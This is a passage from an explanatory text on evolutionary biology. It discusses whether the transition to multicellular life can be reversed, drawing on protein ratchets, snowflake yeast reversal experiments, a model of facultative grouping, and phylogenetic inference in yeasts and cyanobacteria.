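The single ancestral protein could do both jobs, while each of its descendants could do only one. Together with the reconstructed ancestor of Vma16, the single ancestral protein also restored growth in yeast that lacked all three ring proteins, so the older, two-part ring could replace the modern one in these tests.

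Each descendant had lost the ability to fit against certain neighbours in the ring. Finnigan and colleagues showed this by fusing ancestral proteins to one side or the other of Vma16, which fixed their positions. The single ancestor worked on either side, but early Vma3 worked only on one and early Vma11 only on the other, so a complete ring now needed both.

Very few mutations produced most of this effect. The two lineages had accumulated 25 and 31 amino acid changes. The researchers took the changes that living fungi have conserved and introduced them one at a time into the ancestral protein. A single change from the Vma11 lineage abolished the ancestral protein's ability to replace Vma3, and one from the Vma3 lineage greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11. Mutations that damage one surface of a protein are common, so the extra complexity did not require an improbable series of improvements.

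The experiment is strong evidence that losses alone could have made both copies necessary, but weaker evidence that the losses brought no benefit. The mutation that stopped the ancestor from replacing Vma3 also made it better at replacing Vma11. Finnigan and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation may have raised fitness, although they found no sign of a new function. A growth test could also miss an advantage of 0.01%, which selection can act on in a population of millions. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, Doolittle (2012) accepts that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage, but considers neutrality the most reasonable default.

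The same thing may have happened repeatedly. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* found at least eight other duplications resembling the split between Vma3 and Vma11. This repetition suggests that dependence evolves easily this way, though repeated selection for specialised copies could leave a similar pattern. The paper also reports that later imaging showed eight proteins in the ring rather than six, which does not affect the argument.

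### Protein pairs that cannot come apart

A more general mechanism may lock many proteins together. Some amino acids are hydrophobic, meaning that they repel water. On the exposed surface of a single protein, they can make the protein unstable and cause copies of it to clump. Where two proteins press against each other, the shared surface stays dry, so hydrophobic amino acids do no harm there while the proteins stay together. Mutation keeps producing them, and selection does not remove them. Eventually the surface contains more of them than a protein could tolerate on its own.

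The Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) describes how Georg Hochberg and colleagues at the University of Chicago discovered this ratchet. They studied the receptors that detect steroid hormones, some of which work in pairs. The surface that joins one such pair has lasted for hundreds of millions of years, but the team could not detect that it contributed to the receptor's function. Exposing the surface to water made the protein less stable and made it clump. The team then examined hundreds of families of proteins that form complexes and found signs of the same process in most of them.

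One branch of the receptor family did stop forming pairs. Its receptors have an extra tail that covers the hydrophobic patch. Adding the tail to the older receptor did not separate the pair, so other changes must have contributed. Removing the tail from this branch's receptors did not make them pair up again. The tail had itself become entrenched, so the branch had replaced its dependence on pairing with a dependence on the tail, much as transmissible tumours left one body and came to depend on others.

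These proteins pair with copies of themselves, which makes the case relatively simple. Joseph Thornton, who led the research with Hochberg, says in UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* that other interactions in cells may have accumulated through a similar acquired dependence. This has not yet been tested.

### Many ways to break, few ways to repair

A simple calculation shows why such losses are hard to undo. Suppose a cell needs a certain function to live alone, its group now supplies that function, and the function depends on 100 letters of DNA. Each letter can change in three ways, all of which destroy the function, and only the original letter restores it. While the cell stays in its group, these changes are neutral, so each is equally likely to be the next to spread. Once m letters have changed, m possible changes would repair one of them and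 3 × (100 − m) would break another, ignoring changes from one wrong letter to another.

| Letters broken (m) | Chance that the next change is a repair | Chance of repairing all m before another letter breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 298 | 1 in 298 |
| 2 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 4.3 million |
| 5 | 1 in 58 | 1 in 18 billion |

The last column shows how quickly a direct return becomes improbable, even though each break was harmless when it happened. Its values are not the chance of ever returning, since a lineage could break more letters and still recover later.

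Selection for solitary life would favor only the final repair. Suppose a population contains a billion cells and any particular letter change arises once in 3 billion divisions. If one letter is broken, a repaired cell appears about every three generations, and selection can spread it. If two are broken, cells with one repair have no advantage and become more common only by chance, so a cell with both repairs would take on the order of 100,000 generations to appear. Such breakages are therefore a form of type 2 ratcheting.

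Thornton's laboratory had already measured a barrier of this kind in a real protein. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, reconstructed two ancient versions of a hormone receptor. The older version responded to several hormones, while the later one, about 40 million years younger, responded only to cortisol. Changing just seven of the 37 amino acids that differed between them was enough to make the older version specific to cortisol.

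When the researchers reversed those seven changes in the later protein, it no longer responded to any hormone. Another five changes had altered the surrounding structure, so part of the protein no longer fitted in its ancestral position. Reversing these five as well largely restored the ancestral function. But reversing the five without also reversing the two changes that had first switched the receptor to cortisol gave no improvement and usually did harm. Selection for the old function therefore could not have led the protein back by this path.

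The five restrictive changes probably improved the new function or were neutral when they arose, so this is not a pure case of neutral evolution. But it shows that a barrier can form as a side effect of changes that spread for other reasons or by chance. Bridgham and colleagues note that unknown mutations might open another route, though a more complicated one than the original. They also expect changes with a simple genetic basis to remain easy to reverse.

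### Entrenchment in a simulated protein

One receptor cannot show how common such barriers are. In *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*, Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014) simulated thousands of changes in a protein that was not adapting to anything new. The protein was under purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations and so tends to keep a protein working as it already does.

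They chose a bacterial protein of 238 amino acids whose structure is known. For each mutant, a computer program modelled the folded shape and estimated its stability. Fitness was highest at the natural protein's stability and fell if a mutant was less or more stable. At each step the program generated ten replacements of one amino acid, two deletions and one insertion. It then selected one to spread, according to how likely each was to take over a population of 10,000. Each of the 100 runs continued for 50 such substitutions, enough to change about a fifth of the protein. Fitness fell by only about 0.05 per cent on average, so most changes that spread were close to neutral.

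Shah and colleagues then measured how much harder each substitution became to reverse. In their notation, f is fitness, i is the substitution of interest and j is a later one. Entrenchment, E, compares the fitness effect of i at the two times:

E = [log f(with i, after j) − log f(without i, after j)] − [log f(just after i) − log f(just before i)]

If reversing the substitution immediately would lower fitness by 0.01 per cent, and reversing it after 20 more substitutions would lower fitness by 0.2 per cent, E is about 0.0019. A positive E means that later changes have made reversal more harmful.

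E was positive for about 81 per cent of the pairs of substitutions, and its average was equivalent to a loss of fitness of about 0.18 per cent. By the formula used in the simulation, a reversal that reduces fitness by that much is about 3.5 million times less likely to take over the population than a neutral one. For 60 per cent of substitutions, reversal also tended to become more harmful as further changes accumulated, a trend that Shah and colleagues describe as modest. The other 40 per cent showed no upward trend.

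The results did not depend much on the assumption that extra stability is harmful. When the researchers made it harmless, about 71 per cent of substitutions were entrenched, and the proportion whose reversal became increasingly harmful stayed at 60 per cent. The kind of selection mattered more. When they moved the ideal stability away from its starting value, so that the protein had to adapt, earlier substitutions became easier to reverse, which shows that long evolution does not entrench every change, even within a single protein. Beneficial mutations can have partly the same effect, so losing one matters less once others are present.

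In the 1980s, the philosopher William Wimsatt, whom Shah and colleagues cite, developed a broader idea called generative entrenchment. A feature is entrenched to the extent that other features depend on it, especially those that develop later. Changing how an embryo sets up its head and tail, for instance, would disturb much of the body that forms afterwards. Suppose 20 later features depend on an early one, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a change to it. The chance that all 20 survive is only about 12 per cent. Features with many dependents therefore tend to change less during evolution than those with few. Wimsatt's idea applies whether or not the later features are useful, and constructive neutral evolution explains how dependents could accumulate without being useful.

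### Yeast clusters that persist as passengers

In snowflake yeast, selection can favour a mutation that creates groups even when living in a group brings no benefit. Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier (2026), in *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, mixed equal numbers of snowflake clusters and single cells. The strains differed only in whether the gene *ACE2* worked. They let the mixture grow until it ran out of food and diluted it a thousandfold in fresh liquid every two days, for more than 100 generations. They did not select for fast sinking or large size.

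The proportion of snowflakes did not change significantly, so disabling *ACE2* seemed to be neutral under these conditions. However, the experiment was too short to detect a very small disadvantage. A disadvantage of 1 per cent per generation would have reduced the snowflakes from half the mixture to about 27 per cent after 100 generations, but one of 0.1 per cent would have left them at about 47.5 per cent, which would have been hard to distinguish from no change. Earlier experiments in other conditions found that clusters were less fit than single cells.

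But when both strains also lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps cells begin a new round of division, snowflakes took over rapidly. They also spread when the cells made too much of the protein from *WHI5*, which *CLN3* normally counteracts.

Ducrocq and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing growth rate, final yield, survival without food and the time cells took to start dividing again once food returned. Only the last differed. Cells without *CLN3* are slow to resume division, and disabling *ACE2* partly corrected the delay. The snowflakes lost their advantage when the researchers kept the cultures growing continuously, and the advantage increased when the cultures went without food for five days instead of two.

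The advantage might still have come from living in a cluster, so the team tested the mutation and the clustering separately. They deleted five other genes whose enzymes help daughter cells detach. This yeast formed similar clusters with *ACE2* intact, but had no advantage when *CLN3* was missing. The team also used sound waves to break up snowflakes that lacked both *ACE2* and *CLN3*. The loose cells still resumed division faster than cells that lacked only *CLN3*.

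*ACE2* is pleiotropic, with two unrelated effects. It switches on the enzymes that separate daughter cells, and it restrains a gene called *KSS1*. Without *ACE2*, *KSS1* becomes more active and increases the activity of *CLN1*, which can partly take over from *CLN3*. Deleting *KSS1* as well removed the benefit entirely. Ducrocq and colleagues call the cluster a "passenger phenotype", which spreads because the same mutation has another effect that selection favours.

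A variant of the gene *AMN1* found outside the laboratory had the same two effects. Its protein causes the cell to break down the Ace2 protein. When the team put this variant into laboratory yeast, the cells formed clusters, and the clusters spread when *CLN3* was missing or *WHI5* was too active. One reviewer called the system "somewhat artificial" because the competing strains carried defects in important cell-division genes. Ducrocq and colleagues agree that they have shown what could happen but have no evidence that it did happen in the history of yeast.

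The experiment shows how clusters could be maintained, but not that they are irreversible. In yeast without *CLN3*, repairing *ACE2* would separate the cells but also bring back the delay, so selection would oppose that reversal. A different mutation might switch the separation enzymes back on while leaving *ACE2* disabled. Yeast with that mutation would live as single cells and keep the advantage, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would do worse than clusters. In yeast with normal *CLN3*, clusters and single cells were equally fit, and Ducrocq and colleagues suggest that lineages could easily switch between the two.

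If an unrelated benefit allows clusters to persist for many generations, even temporarily, their cells have time to accumulate ratcheting mutations or lose functions they no longer use. A barrier to reversal could then develop in a lineage that never gained anything from forming groups.

### From molecules to whole cells

The main objection is that molecular cases may not generalize to whole organisms. Vma3 and Vma11 never lived or reproduced on their own, so their dependence on each other is not a transition in individuality. Losing one surface of a protein may barely harm a cell, but losing the ability to feed or divide alone is a drastic change that is unlikely to be neutral. Many microbes also live in enormous populations, where selection can act on very small disadvantages.

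A drastic dependence, such as a cell's inability to feed itself, can build up from small losses. If the group always supplies a nutrient, mutations can damage the cell's own pathway for making it, one enzyme at a time, and the first break already makes the rest of the pathway useless. Bridgham and colleagues think that higher levels of organisation could show similar ratchets, wherever changes to one gene or developmental process undermine the conditions that another needs to return to its earlier state. Group life may also make chance more important, since Pentz and colleagues found that clonal clusters were more exposed to genetic drift.

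This reply works only if the group supplies the function without interruption and members that lose it are almost as fit as those that keep it. Mitochondria meet the first condition because they never leave the cell, but slime mould amoebae do not, because they feed and divide alone. Neutral entrenchment is therefore most plausible after something else has made group life continuous, and less plausible as the reason a lineage first stopped living alone.

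Nobody has yet shown that neutral changes alone trapped a lineage of cells in a group. Researchers could adapt Finnigan and colleagues' method by restoring lost ancestral genes to cells that can no longer live alone. If the cells regained independence, and groups with the restored genes competed equally well with groups that lacked them, neutral loss would be a good explanation. A small advantage in the past would still be hard to rule out, as Doolittle said of the pump.

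## The case that reversal stays possible

Many groups may last only because their surroundings still favour group life. On this view, if the surroundings change, mutant cells that live alone outcompete their grouped relatives. The sweat bees that returned to solitary breeding where the season is short fit this pattern. Yeast allows a more direct test, because researchers can remove whatever favoured the groups and watch what evolves.

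### What group life costs

Natural selection favours breaking up a group only if living in it has some disadvantage. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018), in *The Cost of Being Big*, measured that disadvantage in snowflake yeast. They took one isolate from each of five of the ten populations that Ratcliff and colleagues had selected for fast sinking over 60 days. They mixed each isolate with its single-celled ancestor, either in shaken liquid or on agar plates, and moved a 200th of the culture to fresh food each day without selecting for fast sinking. After three transfers, the clusters' fitness was about 10 per cent below the ancestor's in liquid and about 20 per cent below on plates.

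These fitness disadvantages compound quickly. If the single cells multiply 200-fold each day, a 10 per cent disadvantage reduces the ratio of clusters to single cells by a factor of 1.7 at every transfer, and a 20 per cent disadvantage reduces it by a factor of 2.9. Starting from equal numbers, clusters would make up about 17 per cent of the population after three transfers in liquid, but only 4 per cent on plates.

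The figures differ in other yeast. Ducrocq and colleagues detected no disadvantage from disabling *ACE2* in a laboratory strain. Kuzdzal‐Fick, Chen and Balázsi (2019), in *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, compared a clumping strain bred from baking yeasts with its single-celled descendants. The clumps grew about 8 per cent more slowly over 90 minutes, but the difference only just reached statistical significance in an analysis that pooled two strains.

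| Yeast | Setting | Cost of living in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes after 60 days of selection for sinking | Agar plates | About 20 per cent |
| Snowflakes after 60 days of selection for sinking | Rich liquid, shaken | About 10 per cent |
| Clumping strain bred from baking yeasts | Synthetic liquid, shaken | About 8 per cent |
| Laboratory strain with *ACE2* deleted | Minimal liquid with added nutrients | None detected |

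Cluster size probably explains much of the variation. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano treated a cluster as a ball in which only the outermost 7.5 micrometres grows. That layer makes up 88 per cent of the volume of a ball with a radius of 15 micrometres, but only 58 per cent of one twice as wide. When they ranked the five isolates by the predicted share of growing cells, the order exactly matched the isolates' ranking by fitness in liquid, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. The isolates had evolved under selection for size, and clusters of the one they studied most closely averaged 146 cells. Ducrocq and colleagues used yeast that had not been selected for size, and counted any group of four or more attached cells as a snowflake.

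The growth medium matters too. In the curves that Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano fitted to one isolate, clusters grew about 22 per cent more slowly than single cells in full-strength medium, and about 41 per cent more slowly when food was scarce enough to halve the single cells' maximum growth rate. Scarcity would therefore tend to increase the clusters' disadvantage, yet Ducrocq and colleagues found no disadvantage in a leaner medium. This suggests that cluster size or the strain's genetic background mattered more than the medium in their experiment. Growing the same strains in both media would settle the question.

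Whether cells benefit from living in a group can depend on where the group is, even when the cells and their food stay the same. For example, cells in a *Pseudomonas fluorescens* mat would still make glue if the mat were away from the surface of a still liquid, but they would lose the extra oxygen they get at the surface.

Equal fitness between clusters and single cells only partly supports the view that groups can easily dissolve. Lineages could then switch freely between the two forms. Ducrocq and colleagues point out that some wild yeasts already do so within one life cycle, forming clusters when their cells have one set of chromosomes and living singly when they have two. But selection would not favour reversion, so single-celled mutants could take over only by chance.

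### Snowflake yeast on agar plates

To test whether the costs would bring single cells back, Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano started 15 populations on agar plates and 15 in shaken liquid, with three from each of the five isolates in each setting. Every day for 30 days, they moved 1/200 of each population to fresh medium. For the plates, they washed the cells off in salt water and spread a sample on new agar.

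At the start, 10 to 30 per cent of the particles in each population consisted of one to three cells, but these were young pieces that would grow into full clusters. After four days on plates, single cells were the majority in most populations, and by day 17 they dominated most of them. Single cells isolated on day 17 no longer grew into clusters, so the change was heritable. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano estimated that reversal took about two weeks.

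In liquid, the clusters changed little for the first 14 days. After 30 days they were smaller, but single cells were still rare. Ratcliff told the researchers that clusters had remained dominant for 160 days in similar experiments.

The difference in the clusters' fitness disadvantage can explain some of this difference in speed. Suppose that one cell in a million starts as a single-celled mutant, and that single cells multiply 200-fold each day. Mutants with a 20 per cent advantage would make up half the population after about 13 transfers, and those with a 10 per cent advantage after about 26. However, a constant 10 per cent disadvantage would have eliminated the clusters from liquid long before day 160, so the disadvantage must have shrunk as they evolved. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano explain that selection in liquid favours smaller clusters only until every cell has enough room and food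 to grow at full speed. Clusters that small grow as fast as single cells, so there is little further pressure to separate.

Clusters and single cells grew at nearly the same rate on agar plates, yet the disadvantage of clustering was twice as large there. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano attribute the larger disadvantage to local competition. In a shaken flask, food reaches every cluster from all sides, but on agar a cell depends on the food around the spot where it lands, and a cell in a cluster has to share that food with its relatives.

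They tested this explanation in a simulation that divided a plate into patches with equal amounts of food and scattered 50,000 cells over it. Half were single cells, which landed in up to 25,000 places. The other half belonged to clusters averaging 146 cells, so they landed in only about 170 places. Both kinds of yeast had the same growth rate. Once the cells in a patch had used up its food, the surplus cells spread to the eight surrounding patches. After 24 simulated hours, the program diluted the cells 200-fold and scattered them over a new plate.

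A cluster usually outcompeted a single cell in the same patch, because it started with more cells and took the food first. But most patches had no cluster, and single cells collected the food there. Larger clusters had lower fitness, though beyond a certain size adding more cells made little difference. This disadvantage was smaller when the plate was more crowded, because single cells then had to share patches too. It was also smaller when colonies spread quickly into neighbouring patches, which let large clusters make up for their poor starting distribution.

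The simulated disadvantages agreed with the measured ones within their margins of error. But the simulation used cluster sizes from only one isolate and did not model nutrients diffusing through the agar. The researchers also washed the cells off and spread them again every day, which gave single cells a new, even distribution that few natural surfaces would provide. The experiment is strong evidence that young groups can revert when conditions become unfavourable, but it provides little evidence of how often such conditions occur in nature.

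Reversal on plates was also incomplete. Very small clusters survived for more than 30 days because they were at little disadvantage. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano estimated that single cells starting at half the population would need about 240 generations, or 35 transfers, to replace these clusters.

These results limit how much ratcheting can have achieved in 60 days. The isolates came from populations that had already evolved higher cell death, the leading candidate for a ratcheting trait, yet they still reverted within weeks. Ratcheting is also harder when living alone has a larger advantage. In Libby and colleagues' model, removing a 20 per cent advantage would take about six average ratcheting mutations, twice as many as removing a 10 per cent advantage. Snowflake yeast may therefore take much longer to become entrenched on a surface than in a flask, if it survives on a surface at all.

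Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano suggest that the same problem hindered early multicellular life on land. Many multicellular organisms that arose there, such as slime moulds, form groups mainly to disperse their spores. Animals evolved ways of moving before they left the water, and land plants evolved new ways of spreading and protecting spores.

### What reverted yeast keeps

A lineage can return to single-celled life and still carry traces of its time in groups. *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolution reversals to unicellularity*, a follow-up study by the same researchers, examined whether those traces make reversal less likely, as both ratcheting and neutral entrenchment would predict.

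Every population rapidly returned to single cells under strong selection against clusters. Adding some selection in favour of clusters barely slowed the return. Chance and each population's history affected how it reverted and how quickly. A few hundred generations in groups were evidently too few to block reversal, although that history might matter more where selection for single cells is weaker.

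*Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2025) followed yeast that had evolved clusters and then reverted on agar. When the researchers let reverted strains reproduce sexually with themselves (selfing), some produced clusters again. Populations founded by the same strains also re-evolved clusters rapidly when the researchers selected for fast sinking.

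Ordinary inheritance can explain how selfing might restore a lost form. These yeast cells carry two copies of each gene. Suppose one copy has a mutation that is enough to free the cell from its cluster, and the other copy is unchanged. In selfing, the cell makes spores with one copy each, and the spores pair up. On average, a quarter of the offspring receive two unchanged copies and form clusters. If both copies had mutated, all the offspring would live singly, which could be why only some strains produced clusters again.

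Such a strain has reverted in that its cells live and divide separately generation after generation, but it still carries the mutations that once made it form clusters, along with a later change that masks them. The internal structure of the new clusters also differed between some populations. According to the study, the earliest adaptive changes in a lineage had lasting effects, even over a few hundred generations. In this case they made it easier to return to group life, so a lineage's history can help later transitions as well as hinder them.

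### Selecting single cells from clumping yeast

Snowflake yeast was produced in the laboratory, and its clusters had existed for only 60 days before the plate experiment began. Kuzdzal‐Fick and colleagues started instead from TBR1, a strain descended from baking yeasts that already formed clumps. They first checked that the clumps were clonal by mixing red and green versions of the strain. After seven days, they found 205 purely red clumps and 129 purely green ones, so the cells were staying attached after division rather than gathering from different places.

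They then reversed the procedure that had produced snowflakes. Each day, they let the culture stand for 45 minutes so that large clumps sank, then started the next culture from the top of the liquid. After 28 rounds, they compared these populations with others they had mixed thoroughly before each transfer. They did the same with KV38, another clumping strain.

| Strain | Cells per clump at the start | After 28 rounds of sampling from the top | After 28 rounds of thorough mixing |
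|---|---|---|---|
| TBR1 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| KV38 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

These are estimates from the average diameters of clumps and cells. By the same method, a standard laboratory strain considered single-celled averaged 2 cells, because a budding cell still has its daughter attached. The average clump diameter also fell in the thoroughly mixed populations, but the change was not statistically significant. Four weeks without selection for sinking or floating were therefore not enough to produce a clear reversal.

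The researchers sequenced one isolate from each of the three TBR1 populations they had sampled from the top. All three had mutations in the gene *AMN1*. One isolate contained two clones, each with its own *AMN1* mutation, which brought the total to four different mutations. Two would prevent the cell from making a working protein, and the other two probably weaken the protein.

A mutation that disables *AMN1* stops the cell from breaking down Ace2, so daughter cells separate again. Reversal in this yeast therefore requires breaking a gene, which many different mutations can do. In the calculation about broken genes in the discussion of neutral entrenchment, reversal was harder because a cell had to repair specific letters of DNA. Snowflakes with a deleted *ACE2* gene are closer to that case. Reversal is thus genetically easier when the group formed by gaining an active function than when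 it formed by losing one.

Kuzdzal‐Fick and colleagues also tested what the single-celled descendants had lost. They exposed both the single-celled and multicellular forms to stress and measured how much each grew in 90 minutes, compared with unstressed yeast of the same form.

| Stress | Growth of clumps, relative to unstressed clumps | Growth of single cells, relative to unstressed single cells |
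|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent ethanol | 79 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 98 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Rapid freezing and thawing | 110 per cent | 85 per cent |

The clumps may have grown better after freezing because freezing broke some of them up, giving the inner cells more food. Selection from the top of the tube did not in itself weaken the yeast, since the ordinary laboratory strain went through the same procedure without losing stress resistance.

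Combined with the unstressed growth rates, these results give a rough idea of when clumping is an advantage. Clumps and single cells would do equally well if peroxide stress took up a little over a quarter of their time, or ethanol stress a little over a third. Below those levels, single cells would be favoured because they grow faster. The figures come from 90-minute trials and have wide margins of error, but they show how a modest change in the frequency of stress could change which form selection favours.

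### A model in which better growth ends group life

Groups can also disappear without a lasting change in the environment. Isaksson, Lind and Libby (2025), in *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity*, modelled facultative multicellularity, in which cells can live alone and form groups only when they need protection. Libby and Ratcliff had earlier proposed ratcheting.

In the model, the environment alternates between a neutral period, when cells multiply at a rate b, and a period of stress such as drought or antibiotics, when exposed cells die at a rate d. Cells can gather into groups when stress begins. Those on the outside die at the same rate as lone cells, but those inside are safe until they have to replace an outer cell that has died. The disadvantage of grouping is a delay, τ_G, because cells need time to form a group and more time to break it up once the stress ends, when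 their single-celled competitors are already dividing.

Let R be the number of inner cells divided by the number of outer cells when the group forms. The benefit of grouping then follows in a few steps:

1. A group begins with 1 + R cells for every outer cell. While inner cells remain, the outer layer stays the same size and loses cells at a rate d, so the inner cells last for a time R/d.
2. By then, the proportion of the group still alive is 1/(1 + R).
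3. Over the same time, the surviving proportion of unprotected single cells would be e^(−R).
4. Grouping therefore multiplies survival by e^R/(1 + R).
5. The delay in returning to growth multiplies the population by e^(−bτ_G), which is less than 1.

Groups have the advantage if the product of the two factors is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the condition in Isaksson and colleagues' paper:

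bτ_G < R − ln(1 + R)

The left side is the growth that cells miss by joining a group, and the right side is the value of the protection. The condition assumes that the stress lasts long enough to use up all the inner cells.

The table applies it to one hypothetical group with few inner cells and to the four shapes that Isaksson and colleagues use as examples. The last column gives the longest delay at which groups still win when b is 1.1, its starting value in their simulations. Each period in those simulations lasts 10 units of time.

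| Shape of group | R | Threshold, R − ln(1 + R) | Longest delay that still favours groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few inner cells | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Flat sheet | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Rod | 1.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Tightly packed ball | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Ball with half its surface covered | 5 | 3.21 | 2.92 |

A group with R = 2 can tolerate a delay nearly ten times as long as a group with R = 0.5 can. Groups that enclose few cells are therefore the most likely to revert.

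The condition also shows how a beneficial mutation can end group life. For a packed ball with a delay of 0.8 and a growth rate of 1.1, the missed growth is 0.88, just below the threshold of 0.90, so groups have the advantage. A mutation that raises the growth rate by 5 per cent brings the missed growth to 0.92, above the threshold. The mutation helps every cell, but single cells gain more because they spend no time forming and leaving groups. Once it has spread, mutants that never form groups can take over. Isaksson and colleagues give the example of bacteria that survive an antibiotic by forming a protective film. If they later evolve resistance to the drug, forming the film only delays their growth.

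The order of mutations also matters. If the delay shortens first, groups can keep their advantage even if growth rate later increases. If growth rate increases first, the lineage may revert to single cells, and mutations that shorten the delay then have no benefit for selection to act on. The lineage is then likely to stay single-celled, so entrenchment can preserve the single-celled state as well as groups.

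Isaksson and colleagues simulated 10,000 lineages for each of several sets of starting values and followed each lineage until 50 mutations had spread. Besides forming groups, cells could evolve to switch into a resistant state in which they did not divide. Between 10 and 35 per cent of the lineages that evolved either response had returned to plain single-celled life by the end, although the cycle of stress and growth never changed and every mutation that spread was beneficial. Some of these lineages had evolved only the resistant state, so the range does not measure how often groups disappeared. The results varied considerably with the starting values, and reversals became less common when the researchers also allowed neutral mutations to spread.

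The simulated groups are closer to slime moulds than to animals. Their cells gather from the surroundings, never reproduce inside the group and live alone between periods of stress, so they have not undergone a transition in individuality. In the model, a useful group stage can disappear from a life cycle without any change in the selection that produced it. This result does not apply directly to a lineage whose cells no longer have a solitary stage.

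### Yeasts and cyanobacteria

Reversals in nature take far longer than an experiment, so biologists have to infer them from family trees. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano refer to several cases in which multicellular lineages became single-celled. Yeasts are a prominent example. Most fungi grow as branching filaments, while yeasts occur on several separate branches of the fungal family tree. Biologists generally think many yeasts descend from filamentous ancestors, so baker's yeast may itself have evolved from a multicellular fungus.

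Many of these yeasts have kept some ability to grow as groups. Ducrocq and colleagues describe how *Candida albicans* grows either as single cells or as filaments, depending on its surroundings. When nitrogen is scarce, baker's yeast can form chains of elongated, attached cells that reach new sources of food. In such species, evolution may have changed how often cells live in groups without removing the ability to form them. The yeasts are therefore good evidence that lineages can leave filamentous life, but weaker evidence that they can recover abilities they have completely lost.

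Cyanobacteria include single-celled species and filamentous ones such as *Anabaena*, and some family trees suggest that certain single-celled species had filamentous ancestors. This is hard to establish because filaments are very ancient in this group, and living single-celled and filamentous species are mixed together on the tree. The same pattern could result from several origins of filaments or from one early origin followed by several losses.

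The inferred history of a trait can depend heavily on the assumed rates of gain and loss. Suppose four species branch off one after another. The first is filamentous and the second is single-celled. The last two are each other's closest relatives, and one is filamentous while the other is single-celled. Three histories explain this pattern with only two changes. Filaments could have evolved twice from a single-celled ancestor. Two lineages descended from a filamentous ancestor could each have lost their filaments. Or filaments could have been lost once, in the ancestor of the last three species, and then evolved again in one of them.

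The table compares the three histories. The comparison assumes that both possible ancestors are equally likely beforehand and that every branch has the same chance of change. It leaves out histories with more than two changes.

| Assumed chance of change on a branch | Two gains, no reversal | One reversal, one regain | Two reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 per cent, loss 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 90 per cent |
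| Gain and loss equal | 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Gain 10 per cent, loss 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |

The species are the same in every row, but the probability of at least one reversal ranges from 99 per cent to 10 per cent. Researchers usually estimate the rates from the tree itself, which helps when the tree is large and includes many changes. It helps much less when changes are few, because the estimates then depend on the same uncertain history the researchers are trying to reconstruct.

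The errors that produced false regains in Goldberg and Igić's 2008 simulations could also make groups appear to have reverted when they had not. One error was ignoring a trait's effect on how fast species multiply. Suppose that filamentous lineages double in number every 10 million years and single-celled ones every 20 million, and that no filamentous lineage ever reverts. After 100 million years, one filamentous lineage would have become 1,024 species, and one single-celled lineage only 32. If filaments had evolved several times, the remaining single-celled species would be scattered among much larger filamentous groups. Researchers who assumed that both kinds multiply at the same rate could mistake these single-celled species for descendants of filamentous ancestors.

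The opposite error can occur if single-celled lineages multiply faster. A few reversals could then produce so many single-celled species that the common ancestor appears to have been single-celled too. Evidence from outside the tree can help distinguish these histories. Fossils may show which form came first, and a single-celled species might still carry damaged copies of genes that its relatives need to grow in filaments. For fungi, the partial ability of many yeasts to form filaments is evidence for a filamentous past, although a lineage could also have evolved that ability separately.

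### Groups with little specialisation

Those who think that transitions become irreversible can reply that the groups in nearly all these cases were simple. Each cell in a snowflake can feed and divide, and stays with the others only because its wall remains attached. Damage to one gene could return the clumping yeast to single cells. Isaksson and colleagues say that early forms of multicellularity are usually only one mutation away from single-celled life. They also expect clonal groups to have more opportunity than aggregative ones to evolve traits that limit reversion, because the cells in clonal groups stay together longer.

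Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano accept much of this. They expect rapid reversals mainly in the early stages of a transition, and fewer once groups have become more integrated and accumulated ratcheting mutations. Their results therefore contradict ratcheting only if its supporters claim it takes hold within a couple of months.

A similar reply applies to the natural cases. Many fungi can regrow from a small fragment of a filament, so their cells have kept most of what they need to live alone. In filamentous cyanobacteria without specialised cells, each cell can photosynthesise and divide. *Anabaena* is more specialised. Its cells that capture nitrogen depend on their neighbours for the products of photosynthesis, but its other cells can still divide and keep the lineage going. Animal cells depend on one another far more, and no free-living single-celled species is known to descend from an animal.

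Defenders of this reply have to accept that if simple groups can revert this easily, nothing inside them explains how they lasted long enough to become complex. Either they lived for a very long time in conditions that favoured groups, or group life reduced their fitness very little, or the lineages that survive today are the few that happened not to revert.

A group with some division of labour would be a more demanding test than snowflake yeast. Researchers could grow *Volvox*, which has sterile body cells, in conditions that favour small size and do not require swimming, much as agar plates removed the benefits of clustering in yeast. Its germ cells can already feed and divide, so a mutation that separated their daughters might be enough to produce a single-celled alga. If such mutants appeared and spread, sterile cells would be a weaker barrier to reversal than the theories of specialisation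 and permanent commitment suggest. If they appeared but grew poorly, that would suggest ratcheting. If they never appeared in very large populations, the obstacle would more likely be the number of genetic changes that separation requires.

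## Does the barrier to reversal grow with time?

Snowflake yeast clusters that had evolved for 60 days went back to single cells within weeks when Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano grew them on agar plates. Animals have lived as groups of cells for hundreds of millions of years, and biologists know of no free-living single-celled species that descended from an animal. Age might explain the difference, if the barrier to reversal grows as a lineage spends longer in groups. But animals also have specialised cells, which snowflake yeast lacks, so age alone may matter little.

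The rival explanations predict different outcomes if researchers were to move lineages with short and long histories of group life to conditions that favour single cells.

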